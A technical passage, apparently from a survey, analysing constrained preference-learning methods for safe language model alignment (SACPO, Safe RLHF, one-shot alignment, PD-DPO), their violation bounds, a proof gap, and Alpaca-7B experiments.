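exp((learned h − true h)/β) × (true Z / learned Z).

Both factors lie between exp(−e/β) and exp(e/β), so no response becomes more than exp(2e/β) times as likely as it should be. With β = 0.1, an error of 0.01 allows a factor of 1.22, and an error of 0.1 allows a factor of 7.4. Wachi, Tran and colleagues base their violation bound on this ratio. They need to know how accurate the scores are, but they don't have to track the policy through every training step.

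The same formula applies to methods that don't train a separate reward or cost model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) solves the unconstrained version for the reward. Z(x) cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, so developers can fit the policy directly to human comparisons. Wachi, Tran and colleagues extend this method to the constrained problem by splitting the exponential into a reward part and a cost part. A developer can train for helpfulness first, then train the resulting model for safety with a KL weight of β/λ.

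All of this applies to whole responses. To pick the next token correctly, a model would have to multiply each token's reference probability by the average of exp(h/β) over every continuation the reference model could write. Computing this average is intractable, and Chittepu and colleagues describe the token-by-token use of their method as a heuristic. The formula also allows π to be any distribution, including ones a neural network may not be able to represent.

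Safe RLHF departs from the formula by dividing the objective by 1 + λ and assigning half of the KL penalty to the cost, which makes the effective KL weight β(1 + λ)/2. The exponent is then 2(r − λc)/(β(1 + λ)), which approaches −2c/β as λ grows. Once λ is large, raising it further therefore barely reduces the cost.

### Easier and harder than a robot

The one-step problem has no unknown dynamics to explore, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls the main appeal of this view. All the factors of 1/(1 − γ) become 1. The policy does not influence which prompts arrive, so averaging the response probabilities of two safe policies gives another safe policy, which was not true for the robot arm. Strong duality is therefore a standard result of convex optimisation.

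The KL penalty also helps damp oscillation. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) warn in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* that ordinary primal-dual training may not settle. They illustrate this with a problem in which the updates spiral outwards, but their example leaves out the KL penalty. In the two-action example with a threshold of 0.5, the policy step from the earlier section becomes x ← x + η(1 − λ − βx) with the penalty included. The updates then converge near the solution whenever the step size η is below 4β, though a large network may behave worse.

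The cost is only a model of human judgements. Each response is also a separate action, and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows more than 10⁴⁴⁷ responses of 100 tokens, so any bound proportional to the number of actions is vacuous. Li and colleagues assume that the reference model gives every response a probability of at least some p_min > 0. This is true of most language models, but p_min cannot exceed one divided by the number of responses. A bound containing 1/p_min is therefore useless, though one containing log(1/p_min), which is at least about 1,000 here, could still be useful.

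Averaging over prompts also makes the strictness of the constraint depend on the mix of training prompts. In the example with λ* = 1.22, every prompt offered a choice between A and B, and the model could pick A 10% of the time. If half of the prompts are instead harmless, with a cost of 0 whatever the model writes, it can pick A on 20% of the others, and λ* falls to 1.14. If 90% are harmless, the constraint holds even if the model always picks A on the rest, so λ* is 0 and the model picks A on more than 99.99% of them. A separate limit for each prompt would prevent this.

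### Is refusing always strictly safe?

A model that always refuses is the obvious candidate for satisfying Slater's condition. It plausibly does so under the labels in Safe RLHF, since a polite refusal rarely poses a risk in any of the 14 categories. This is easy to check by using the cost model to score a standard refusal on a sample of prompts. The result depends on the threshold d. An average cost of −2 gives a slack of 2 when d = 0, but fails the condition when d = −3.

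With a KL penalty, the reward R in the ceiling on the multiplier, (R* − R(π̄))/ξ, includes the penalty, so a refusing policy π̄ that is far from the reference model raises the ceiling. The refusing policy closest to the reference model gives only that model's own refusals, in their original proportions. If the reference model refuses 1% of the time on every prompt, the KL divergence is log(100), or about 4.6, which adds only 0.46 to the numerator at β = 0.1. Always giving one fixed refusal that the reference model writes with probability 10⁻⁹ would add 2.1. If the reference model never refuses some prompt, any policy that always refuses it has infinite divergence, so refusing there is not an option.

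A model can't satisfy its constraints by always refusing if one of them limits refusals. In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) trains a small model that handles images and text, with a limit of 10% on harmful help for harmful prompts and 10% on refusals of benign ones. A model that always refuses exceeds the second limit by 90 percentage points. A strictly feasible policy has to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, which may be impossible. Suppose a share s of the harmful prompts have the same wording as a share s of the benign ones, as "how do I open this lock?" might. However often the model refuses these, its rates of harmful help and wrongful refusal add up to at least s, so once s reaches 20%, no policy is strictly feasible and Slater's condition fails.

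A suitable policy existed in Han's experiment. With corrected scores, the best variant gave harmful help on an average of 4.8% of about 1,000 adversarial prompts and refused 4% of 100 benign ones, as judged by a separate language model. Without the correction, the scorer overstated the refusal rate by 16 percentage points, so even a model that never refused would have appeared to break the 10% limit. In one run, the multiplier on refusals rose to 2.8 although the real refusal rate was 2%. Slater's condition can therefore fail for the measured cost even when it holds for the true cost.

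The reverse can happen when refusing does harm. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) notes that people who disclose suicidal thoughts are usually expressing distress, not asking for harmful help. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that an abrupt refusal can leave them isolated and may increase the risk of physical harm. Suppose a refusal has a cost of −4 on ordinary prompts and +9 in a crisis. If 2% of prompts come from people in crisis, always refusing has an average cost of −3.74, which satisfies Slater's condition for d = −3. If 10% do, the average cost is −2.7 and this policy no longer satisfies the condition.

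A different reply may restore the slack. *PsychoSafe* (2026) proposes refusals that also offer a brief calming or self-help step, a referral to outside help and a supportive closing. But someone has to show that these replies have a low cost, which is much harder than pointing to a model that always refuses. The labels in Safe RLHF might not distinguish supportive refusals from curt ones. Their self-harm category covers self-inflicted harm and content that promotes it, and a curt refusal doesn't promote self-harm, so annotators would probably mark it as safe.

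## A violation bound when the cost is learned from human judgements

The theorems about robots assume that the learner observes the costs it incurs, at least with noise. The developer of a language model instead has to learn the cost from human judgements. In *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, Wachi and colleagues propose a training method called SACPO and prove a bound on the true constraint violation of a policy trained on learned scores, under assumptions they call mild.

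### Training in two steps

SACPO trains in two steps, first for helpfulness with a KL weight of β, then for safety with a KL weight of β/λ and the helpful model as the reference. If both steps reach their exact optimum, the result is the same as training on both goals at once, and the order of the steps doesn't matter. Each step can use direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs pairs of responses, or Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each response. The helpfulness and safety datasets don't have to share any prompts. A developer can skip the first step by downloading a model that someone else has already trained to be helpful.

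SACPO has no rule for finding λ*, although other methods estimate it. Wachi and colleagues argue that adjusting λ during training is slow and unstable because measurements of a language model's behaviour are noisy. Instead, they train several models, each with a different λ. A variant called P-SACPO trains one model with a deliberately large λ, then averages its weights with those of the helpful model.

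### What the theorem assumes

The theorem is about the policy π̂ that exactly maximises the learned score ĥ = r̂ − λ̂ĉ, minus the KL penalty. Here r̂ and ĉ are the reward and cost functions that best fit the data, and λ̂ is the multiplier the developer chose.

One assumption is Slater's condition. Its slack limits λ*, which appears in the bound.

A much stronger assumption is that the true reward and the true cost are both linear in the same known features. Each prompt and response has a list of k numbers, φ(x, y), and the reward and the cost are each a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights. The assumption comes from Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, who adopted it to keep their presentation clear and expected the analysis to extend to more general functions. It is motivated by the usual design of a reward model, which is a language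 model with one linear layer on top. But training normally changes the layers below too, so the features aren't fixed, and SACPO with DPO doesn't train a separate reward model. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, point out that an earlier guarantee for policies of this linear form doesn't apply directly to large language models.

Linearity matters because it lets the data about some responses determine the scores of all the others. Xiong and colleagues show that without such structure, even infinitely many comparisons don't lead DPO to the best policy if the dataset leaves out some of the responses that policy gives. If the true cost differs from every weighted sum by 0.2 on some responses, more data will not remove that error, and the theorem has no term for it.

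The features have length at most 1 and the weights have length at most B, so every cost is between −B and B, and no violation can exceed 2B. We can't make B small by rescaling the costs, because under the Bradley-Terry model the annotators' choices fix the scale. If B = 1, two costs differ by at most 2, so annotators pick the same response as more harmful at most 88% of the time. If they agree 99.9% of the time on some pair, B has to be at least 3.5.

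Finally, the learned policy has to pass the constraint by its own estimate, so that its average learned cost, Ĉ(π̂), is at most d. This sounds like the easiest condition to check, since a developer could sample some responses and average their scores. But after two rounds of DPO there is no cost model to score them with. The learned cost is implicit in the two policies:

ĉ(x, y) = −(β/λ̂) log(π̂(y|x)/π_r(y|x)) + (a number that depends only on x),

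where π_r is the helpful model from the first step. Comparisons don't reveal the unknown number, so the developer needs a separate cost model or individual safety labels to carry out the check.

### The bound and its terms

If these conditions hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

**V(π̂) ≤ α E[U_c(x, y) exp(2Γ(x, y)/β)],** with y drawn from the optimal policy π*,

where Γ(x, y) = α(U_r(x, y) + λ*U_c(x, y)) + |λ* − λ̂| B.

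U_c measures how poorly the safety data cover a response, and U_r does the same for the helpfulness data. The factor α turns them into limits on the errors, which hold for all responses at once:

|c(x, y) − ĉ(x, y)| ≤ α U_c(x, y), and |r(x, y) − r̂(x, y)| ≤ α U_r(x, y).

Wachi and colleagues call such a limit an uncertainty quantifier. For comparison data,

U(x, y) = √(φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ), where Σ = κI + the sum of (φ₁ − φ₂)(φ₁ − φ₂)ᵀ over all comparisons.

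Here φ₁ and φ₂ are the features of the two responses in a comparison, and κ is a positive constant that makes Σ invertible. With a single feature, Σ is κ plus the sum of the squared differences. If 400 comparisons each have a difference of 0.5, that sum is 100, and a response with φ = 1 has a U of about 0.1. Four times as many comparisons would halve U. But if a feature always has the same value in both responses to a prompt, the comparisons contain no information about its weight. U then stays large however many comparisons there are, which is how the missing zero point of the cost scale enters the theorem.

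Γ bounds the error of the combined score ĥ. It is the sum of the reward error, the cost error multiplied by λ*, and the error from using the multiplier λ̂ instead of λ*. This last error is at most |λ* − λ̂| B because the learned costs are at most B in absolute value.

For comparisons, α is of order γ√(k + log(1/δ)), where γ = 2 + e^B + e^(−B), plus a small term for κ. For individual labels, Wachi and colleagues give α = B(1 + √(log(2/δ)/2)), which is about 2.4B at δ = 0.05. This formula can't be right for all responses at once, because the largest error over k independent directions grows like √k and the formula doesn't contain k. It could hold for one response chosen in advance, but the theorem requires a bound that holds for every response.

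### Where the exponential comes from

The proof starts with a short argument. Since π̂ passes its own check, Ĉ(π̂) ≤ d, and so

C(π̂) − d ≤ C(π̂) − Ĉ(π̂) = E[c(x, y) − ĉ(x, y)] ≤ α E[U_c(x, y)], with y drawn from π̂.

This is already a bound on the violation. It contains no exponential, β, λ* or reward error, and it doesn't require Slater's condition. It holds for any policy that passes the check, even one that training has not fully optimised.

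Its drawback is that it depends on the responses of the learned policy, so nobody can evaluate it before training. Wachi and colleagues want a bound that depends on π* instead, which would show that data covering the best policy are enough. To switch from one policy to the other, they weight each response by π̂(y|x)/π*(y|x). This is the ratio given earlier,

exp((ĥ(x, y) − h*(x, y))/β) × Z*(x)/Ẑ(x),

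where h* = r − λ*c is the true score and Z* and Ẑ are the normalising constants of the two policies. The first factor is at most exp(Γ(x, y)/β). If the second had the same limit, the ratio would be at most exp(2Γ(x, y)/β), and the theorem would follow.

### A gap in the proof

The second factor doesn't have that limit, because the normalising constants depend on every response to the prompt. A lemma in the paper's appendix correctly bounds Z*/Ẑ by the average of exp(Γ/β) over responses from π*. The theorem's proof instead uses the value of exp(Γ/β) at the one response in question, which is too small if the data cover that response better than most. Errors about the other responses can increase the probability of this one.

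The stated bound fails in a small example. Suppose a model either answers or declines, the two are equally helpful, and the reference model does each half the time. Answering has a cost of 0.15, declining has a cost of −0.15, and the threshold is 0. The reference model is then optimal, with λ* = 0. Now suppose the learned cost of answering and the learned reward for declining are each 0.1 too low. Let αU be 0.1 for these two scores and 0.001 for the other two, which are accurate.

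With β = 0.1 and λ̂ = 0, the learned policy answers 73% of the time. It passes the check on learned cost, with an average of −0.004, but its true violation is 0.069. The theorem's formula gives 0.055.

There are two ways to repair the result. One is to replace Γ(x, y) by its largest value over all responses to the prompt, which gives 0.37 in the example. The other is to keep the two averages apart:

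V(π̂) ≤ α E[ E[U_c exp(Γ/β)] × E[exp(Γ/β)] ],

where the inner averages are over responses from π* and the outer one is over prompts. This gives 0.097. The theorem's own formula is correct if U_c and Γ rank the responses to each prompt in the same order. Wachi and colleagues rely on a condition of this kind in a neighbouring lemma, where they treat it as a fact. It does hold if the same data determine both the reward and the cost, but one of SACPO's selling points is that the two datasets can differ.

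### What the bound gives in numbers

If the uncertainties are the same for every response, the gap in the proof makes no difference. If αU = 0.1 for both reward and cost, λ* = 1, the error in λ is 0.1, and B = 1, then Γ = 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3, and the bound is 0.1 × exp(0.6/β). The last column of the table shows how small all three errors would have to be for a bound of 0.1.

| β | Bound if each error is 0.1 | Size of each error for a bound of 0.1 |
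|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.067 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 0.024 |
| 0.01 | 10²⁵ | 0.005 |

No violation can exceed 2 when B = 1, so the bound is vacuous in the last two rows. The SACPO experiments used a β of 0.1 or 0.01. Reducing the errors from 0.1 to 0.005 would take about 400 times as many comparisons. The direct bound, derived before the switch to π*, is 0.1 in all three rows.

A small slack ξ makes this bound much looser. In the primal-dual theorems, the violation bound grows like a power of 1/ξ, but here λ* is inside the exponential. If λ* is 10 and nothing else changes, the bound is 1.1 at β = 1 and about 3 billion at β = 0.1.

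Even an error of 0.1 is optimistic for a real model. For a response that resembles the training data, U is roughly √(k/n) after n comparisons, which makes αU roughly γk/√n. Alpaca-7B, the model in the experiments, has 4,096 features in its final layer, and the dataset had about 30,000 comparisons. If B = 1 and the unspecified constant in α is 1, αU is about 120, so the direct bound is vacuous too. Reducing αU to 0.1 would take about 43 billion comparisons. If the features varied in only ten directions, however, αU would be about 0.3 on the existing data, and the direct bound would be informative.

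Wachi and colleagues also bound how much reward the learned policy loses relative to the optimal policy. If every estimate is exact and λ̂ = λ*, the learned policy is optimal, but the bound is still λ*(B + d) rather than zero. For example, with λ* = 1, B = 1 and d = 0, the bound is 1.

### Why comparisons are a weak signal for large costs

The factor e^B in α comes from the Bradley-Terry model. When one response is much more harmful than another, nearly all annotators agree, and their choices contain little information about how much more harmful it is. They identify the more harmful response 99.3% of the time at a cost difference of 5, and 99.8% of the time at a difference of 6. Distinguishing these two cases takes roughly 80 times as many comparisons as distinguishing a difference of 0 from one of 1.

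The exponent may also be too small. An earlier analysis of the same estimator, *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023), has e^(2B) in the corresponding factor when there is one step and the features have length at most 1. The larger exponent is safer because two costs between −B and B can differ by 2B. For B = 3, γ is 22 with the smaller exponent and 405 with the larger one.

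B would have to be much larger than 3 on the scale of the Safe RLHF cost model. The first-round model had an average cost of −11.64 in the test by Liu, Zheng and Sun, so B would be at least 11.64 and e^B would be more than 100,000.

Training that collects new judgements along the way can avoid the exponential dependence on the range of rewards, which Huang, Zhan and colleagues call an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model. The algorithm in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) needs a number of comparisons that grows only polynomially with the range. It pairs each response from the current policy with one from a recent earlier policy. The two responses are close in quality, so the annotators' choice is informative. If the second response came from the original reference model, the current policy would win nearly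 every time, even when it was still far from the best.

Their result is for reward without a constraint. It also doesn't help SACPO directly, because SACPO uses a fixed dataset in which the responses to compare have already been chosen. A developer who collects new safety data could still use the idea by asking annotators to compare responses of similar harmfulness, rather than comparing dangerous instructions with a polite refusal.

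### Can a method avoid the exponential in 1/β?

The exponential in 1/β isn't entirely an artefact of the proof, though the direct bound might suggest it is. That bound still averages U_c over the learned policy's responses, and at small β the policy may give high probability to the responses that the data cover worst.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues construct an example with four responses. The reference model gives an ordinary response, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other 0, each have a probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. The fourth response is worth 0 and has the remaining probability. With n = 100, there is a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, so the data don't show which one is worth 1. If the learner guesses wrong and β = 0.1, the KL-regularised policy gives the worthless rare response about 60% of the time,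 up from 0.5% in the reference model. The example is about reward, but a learned cost that is too low raises a response's score in the same way.

One remedy, called pessimism, is to subtract the uncertainty from the learned reward before training. Xiong and colleagues prove that the resulting policy falls short of any other policy in their linear class by at most 2α times that policy's average uncertainty, and this bound has no exponential in 1/β. With high probability, the penalised reward is never too high, so the learned policy can't gain from overestimates.

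For a constraint, the corresponding step is to add αU_c to the learned cost and require the average of the sum to be at most d. The true cost is then at most d with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the value of β. This check is conservative, and if αU_c is around 120, as in the calculation for Alpaca-7B, no policy can pass it.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues instead add a stronger penalty for leaving the reference model, based on the χ² divergence, which grows with the ratio π/π_ref itself rather than its logarithm. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty can give a response up to about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times its probability in the reference model. With the added penalty, the limit is about 11 times, up to a constant. In the example with four responses, the worthless one gets a probability of about 3%, down from 60%.

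SACPO can't simply adopt this penalty. Its two steps work because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and Wachi and colleagues note that this makes their method specific to the KL penalty.

### The Alpaca-7B experiment

Wachi and colleagues started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, as in Safe RLHF, and used the same kind of human comparisons. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's responses with the starting model's, judging helpfulness on 129 benign prompts and harmlessness on 83 adversarial ones. The table gives the win rates for the models trained with DPO in both steps with β = 0.1, and for the first-round Safe RLHF model.

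| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF, first round | 59.6% | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness step only | 79.2% | 49.0% |
| SACPO, λ = 1 | 73.1% | 57.2% |
| SACPO, λ = 2 | 72.2% | 69.7% |
| SACPO, λ = 4 | 68.5% | 80.5% |
| SACPO, λ = 10 | 62.7% | 79.3% |
| P-SACPO, 75% weight on the safety-trained model | 76.4% | 76.8% |

SACPO beat Safe RLHF on both measures at λ = 4 and λ = 10, and was about equally harmless at λ = 2. Averaging the network weights gave the best balance. But the results depended heavily on the choice of algorithm. With DPO for helpfulness and then KTO for safety, harmlessness was between 45% and 53%, so the safety training achieved almost nothing. Wachi and colleagues suspect that KTO is unsuited to this step.

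GPT-4 judged every response three times, and the results usually varied by about one percentage point or less. That variation doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. With only 83 adversarial prompts, a harmlessness rate near 80% has a standard error of about 4 points, so the small drop from λ = 4 to λ = 10 isn't meaningful.

The experiment does test one claim of the theory, that the order of the steps doesn't matter. Training for helpfulness with a KL weight of 0.1 and then for safety with 0.01 gave win rates of 62.7% and 79.3%. The reverse order with the same two weights appears to have given 67.2% and 80.7%, assuming the second of the two 0.05 weights listed in the results table should be 0.1. Wachi and colleagues report a larger gap between the two orders, but it comes from a run that used 0.01 for both steps, where the theory doesn't predict the same policy.

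The paper reports no threshold d and no average cost for any of these models, so we can't calculate a violation to compare with the bound. Win rates can't replace these numbers, because a model that lowered the cost of every response from 5 to 4.9 could win every comparison for harmlessness and still exceed a threshold of 0 by 4.9.

Without a threshold, λ* is also undefined, so the error in λ can't be measured. If λ* were 1.5, halfway between the two smallest values in the table, either value would be off by 0.5, and that error alone would multiply the bound by about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and B = 1. The theorem doesn't cover the averaged models, because averaging the weights of two networks doesn't generally produce the closed-form optimum for any λ.

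## Bounds that drop some of these assumptions

The SACPO theorem assumes that costs are linear in known features, that the chosen multiplier λ̂ is close to λ*, and that the developer can check the average learned cost. Two other analyses of the one-response problem drop some of these assumptions. One-shot alignment, Huang and colleagues' method, computes the multiplier before training. Primal-dual direct preference optimisation (PD-DPO) adjusts it during training. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* introduces PD-DPO and is by Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that developed Triple-Q.

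| | SACPO | One-shot alignment | PD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the cost | Linear in k known features | Any, if the average error is small | Any, with a separate value for each prompt and response |
| Multiplier | Chosen by the developer | Computed from learned scores | Learned, below a known limit |
| Zero point of the cost | Needed for the check | Not needed | Set by harm labels |
| Responses the data must cover | Those of the best policy | Those of the trained policy | Those of the best policy and of every policy in training |
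| Policy the bound covers | Exact optimum for the learned scores | Exact optimum for the learned scores | Mixture of all rounds |

### Computing the multiplier first

Huang and colleagues find λ* before training by minimising the convex dual function. They draw many responses to each prompt from the reference model and weight each by exp((r − λc)/β). The weighted average cost estimates the cost of the best policy at that λ, and they adjust λ by gradient steps until this average meets the limit.

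The weighted average can't fall below the cost of the safest response in the sample, so with too few responses per prompt, a strict limit seems to need a higher λ than it does. In the experiments, λ settled with about 600 prompts, but it tended to be too high with fewer than about 100 responses to each, an error that favours safety over helpfulness.

### Costs known only up to a shift

Comparing two responses to a prompt gives the same result whether their costs are 9 and 7 or 1 and −1, so a cost function learned from comparisons may be wrong by any amount f(x) that depends only on the prompt x.

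This shift doesn't affect the one-shot constraint, which requires an improvement of b over the reference model:

C(π) ≤ C(π_ref) − b.

The shift adds the average of f(x) to both sides. It doesn't affect the trained policy either, because the normalising constant removes it.

A developer who needs an absolute threshold d can set b = C(π_ref) − d. This also requires the reference model's true average cost, which the developer could estimate from a labeled sample of the model's responses. An estimate that is 0.5 too low makes the limit 0.5 too high.

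The relative constraint also removes the need for a cost model. One version of the method, PECAN, trains one model only for helpfulness and another only for safety, then computes the scores from their probabilities. The learned cost is −β log(π_safe/π_ref) plus an unknown constant for each prompt, which cancels in the relative constraint.

### What the constant hides

SACPO's theorem needs a limit on the cost error for every response at once. Huang and colleagues need only an average. Let e(x, y) = c(x, y) − ĉ(x, y) be the error of the learned cost, and draw two responses y₁ and y₀ independently from the reference model. The learned cost is accurate to within ε if

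E[(e(x, y₁) − e(x, y₀))²] ≤ ε².

Error is measured only on differences, so shifts don't count as errors. The main theorem then limits the violation to O(ε), a constant times ε, where the constant depends on how far the trained policy π̂ has moved from the reference model.

To see why, let ē(x) be the average error over the reference model's responses to x. If π̂ achieves the required improvement under the learned costs, its violation is at most the average of e − ē over its own responses. Rewriting this as an average over the reference model's responses gives

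V(π̂) ≤ E[(π̂/π_ref − 1)(e − ē)] ≤ **ε √((M − 1)/2),** where M = E[(π̂/π_ref)²].

The last step uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The published bound has 1 + √M instead of √(M − 1), so it is slightly looser and doesn't vanish when π̂ is the reference model.

M can be very large. Suppose the reference model gives a certain response once in a million times, and the learned cost of that response is 10 too low. All other costs are correct. The mistake hardly affects the average, so ε is only 0.014. But if training produces a policy that always gives this response, M is a million and the bound is 10. The actual violation is also 10 if the policy is exactly at the limit under the learned costs.

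More generally, M is at least the exponential of the KL divergence from the reference model. A divergence of 20 makes the constant at least 15,000. Bounded scores guarantee that M is finite, but at β = 0.1 they still allow it to be extremely large.

This bound still has a practical advantage over SACPO's, because a developer can estimate M without knowing the best policy. M equals the average of π̂/π_ref over the trained model's own responses, and the developer can compute both probabilities. The estimate may miss rare responses with very large ratios. The argument also doesn't require π̂ to be optimal, so it applies to any trained network that achieves the improvement under the learned costs.

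The accuracy ε is harder to establish. Huang and colleagues cite a bound on ε² of order log(F/δ)/N for N comparisons and F candidate cost functions. If the candidates are all settings of a network with 7 billion 16-bit weights, log F is about 78 billion. With the roughly 27,000 training comparisons in their dataset, the bound is about 3 million before constants, so it is vacuous. Trained cost models are far more accurate than it guarantees.

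### Must the best policy look safe?

The one-shot theorem also assumes that the true best policy π* satisfies the constraint under the learned costs. If the constraint lowers the best achievable reward, the true cost of π* is exactly at the limit, so any overestimate of its cost relative to the reference model breaks the assumption. Wei and colleagues object that this assumption is hard to verify, which is true because π* is unknown.

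However, the argument for the violation bound doesn't use π*. The assumption matters only for the reward, since a learner that wrongly excludes π* may settle for a less helpful policy. If π* exceeds the limit by u under the learned costs, the extra loss of learned reward is at most λ̂u by strong duality for the learned problem, where λ̂ is the computed multiplier. Adding this term to the reward bound would make the assumption unnecessary there too.

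### Predicted and measured safety gains

Huang and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B with β = 0.1. For each model, they used 128 reference responses to each of 1,000 prompts to predict how much training would reduce the average cost, then trained the model and measured the reduction on test prompts.

| λ | Predicted reduction in cost | Measured, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
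| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions are within the measured interval, and in the other two cases the model was safer than predicted. At λ = 2, the middle of the interval is about 0.2 short of the prediction. This comparison is much better evidence than a win rate because it compares the improvement required with the improvement achieved.

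However, the same cost model scored the responses used for prediction, training and measurement. The experiment therefore shows that a trained network comes close to the theoretical policy, but it gives no information about ε, because the cost model's errors were the same in the prediction and the measurement.

### Learning the multiplier during training

PD-DPO first trains a helpful model π_r with ordinary DPO. It then runs K rounds. In round k, it trains a policy πₖ on the safety comparisons at the current multiplier λₖ, estimates that policy's average cost, and raises or lowers the multiplier, keeping it below 2ρ. The developer has to supply ρ, an upper bound on (R* − R(π̄))/ξ, which is the ceiling that Slater's condition gives for the multiplier.

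The policy step doesn't need a cost model. Its objective is algebraically the same as the DPO loss in SACPO's safety step once the reference model cancels out, though Wei and colleagues present it as new. The new part is the loop that changes λ.

That loop needs the absolute level of the cost, which Wei and colleagues set using harm labels, as Safe RLHF does. Annotators label responses from the reference model, and a response that 73% of them call harmful has a cost of 1. To estimate the cost of πₖ from these labels, the algorithm weights each response by πₖ/π_ref. If the reference model gives a response 1% of the time and πₖ gives it 50% of the time, that response has a weight of 50.

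The theorem covers a uniform mixture of the K policies, not the final one. Li and colleagues say that guarantees for the final policy of such a loop were an open question before their work.

### The error terms

Let P be the number of possible pairs of a prompt and a response, n the number of labelled responses and q the number of labels on each. Rewards lie between −R and R, costs between −C and C, and the threshold is 0. If λ starts at ρ, the violation is at most a constant times the sum of these terms, leaving out logarithms:

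| Source of error | Term |
|---|---|
| Limited number of rounds | C/√K |
| Limited sample of labelled responses | UC√(P/n) |
| Disagreement among labels | (2 + e^C + e^(−C)) × (1 + U√(P/n))/√q |
| Limited safety comparisons | α_C × (uncertainty about the costs of π* and of the trained policies) |
| Limited helpfulness comparisons | α_R × (uncertainty about the rewards of the same policies)/ρ |

The uncertainties have the same form as U_c and U_r in SACPO's theorem. The factors α_C and α_R grow with e^(2C) and e^(2R).

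U is the coverage factor. It is the largest value of πₖ/π_ref in any round, and the theorem guarantees only that

U ≤ exp((2R + 4ρC)/β).

With R = C = ρ = 1 and β = 0.1, this is e⁶⁰, or about 10²⁶. If the developer sets the limit ρ to 2 instead of 1 to be cautious, the worst case rises to about 10⁴³, although Wei and colleagues say that the limit needn't be tight.

P is far larger still, at about 10⁴⁵⁰ for a single prompt with 100-word responses and a 32,000-word vocabulary. With the worst-case U, the developer would need about 10⁵⁰⁴ labelled responses to bring the second term below 0.1. Even if every πₖ stayed close to the reference model and U were only 2, the developer would need more than 10⁴⁵².

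P appears because the analysis treats the costs of different responses as unrelated, so the learner can't infer anything about a third response from comparing two others. The earlier theorem assumes that k known features are enough. PD-DPO in effect sets k = P, which always satisfies that assumption but makes learning infeasible at this scale.

The factor P in the label terms is probably avoidable. The proof ensures that the cost estimate is accurate for every possible policy, but once the comparisons are fixed, the labels affect πₖ only through a single number, λₖ. A proof that covered only this one-parameter family of policies should need far fewer labels, though the factor U would remain.

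The term for safety comparisons has a more basic problem. The comparisons contain no information about the prompt-dependent shift, so the uncertainty about any individual cost has a lower limit. This uncertainty, multiplied by α_C and summed over π* and the trained policies, is at least 2C√|X| for any amount of data, where |X| is the number of prompts. No violation can exceed C, so the published offline bound is always vacuous, even with a single prompt and two responses.

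This looks like a flaw in how the bound is derived, not in the method. In the proof, the cost errors of π* and πₖ enter with opposite signs, so a constant shift in both cancels. Measuring each response relative to the average response to its prompt, as the online version does, would remove the floor. The term would still be about C√P for a response that appears in no comparison.

### Dropping coverage by collecting new data

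The online version, O-PD-DPO, doesn't rely on the original dataset to cover the right responses. In each round, it samples responses from the current policy, and annotators compare them with responses from a fixed baseline policy. Optimistic bonuses make the policy sample unfamiliar responses more often. Annotators also label the current policy's responses, so the factor U disappears.

Wei and colleagues call the resulting guarantee coverage-free and say it is the first for this problem. The bound still depends on P, and becomes informative only once the number of rounds is well above P². The optimism also makes training less safe, because the algorithm judges unfamiliar responses favorably and someone has to read whatever the model writes.

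Their simulation has 30 prompts with 10 responses each. For every prompt, one response is both safe and the most helpful, but it rarely appears in the offline data. Two others are helpful but have a cost of 1. Over 20 runs, the offline algorithm failed to find the best response, while the online one earned more reward and met the constraint.

This supports the idea of exploring, but the simulation was far from meeting the theorem's conditions. For 5,000 rounds, the theorem requires about 84 billion new comparisons per round, and the simulation used 24. Even with the required number, the cost part of the bound would be about 9, while no violation can exceed 1.

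### Dropping the Bradley-Terry model

All the bounds so far assume that a single numerical score explains the annotators' choices. Real preferences may not fit this assumption, because annotators could judge response A more harmful than B, B more harmful than C, and C more harmful than A. The variant PD-IPO uses identity preference optimisation, an alternative to DPO that works with the probabilities of these choices. It defines the cost of a response as the probability that an annotator finds it more harmful than a random response from the reference model, and requires the average cost to be at most κ.

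The reference model always scores ½, so this is another relative constraint. It also doesn't measure how harmful a response is. A policy that is slightly safer than the reference model in 70% of comparisons and catastrophically worse in 30% has an average of 0.3, which satisfies a limit of κ = 0.4.

In return, the factors that grow exponentially with R and C disappear, because the algorithm never converts choices into scores. The coverage factor falls to at most exp((1 + 2ρ)/β), or about 10¹³ at ρ = 1 and β = 0.1. But the square of this factor multiplies the 1/√K term, so reducing that term to 0.1 could take 10⁵⁴ rounds. PD-DPO avoids this by limiting its cost estimates to between −C and C, which would also work here.

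P now appears only inside a logarithm, which is about 1,000 for 100-word responses. This doesn't make the algorithm practical, because it compares every possible response separately. Reaching an error of 0.1 takes on the order of 100,000 comparisons for each of the 10⁴⁵⁰ responses.

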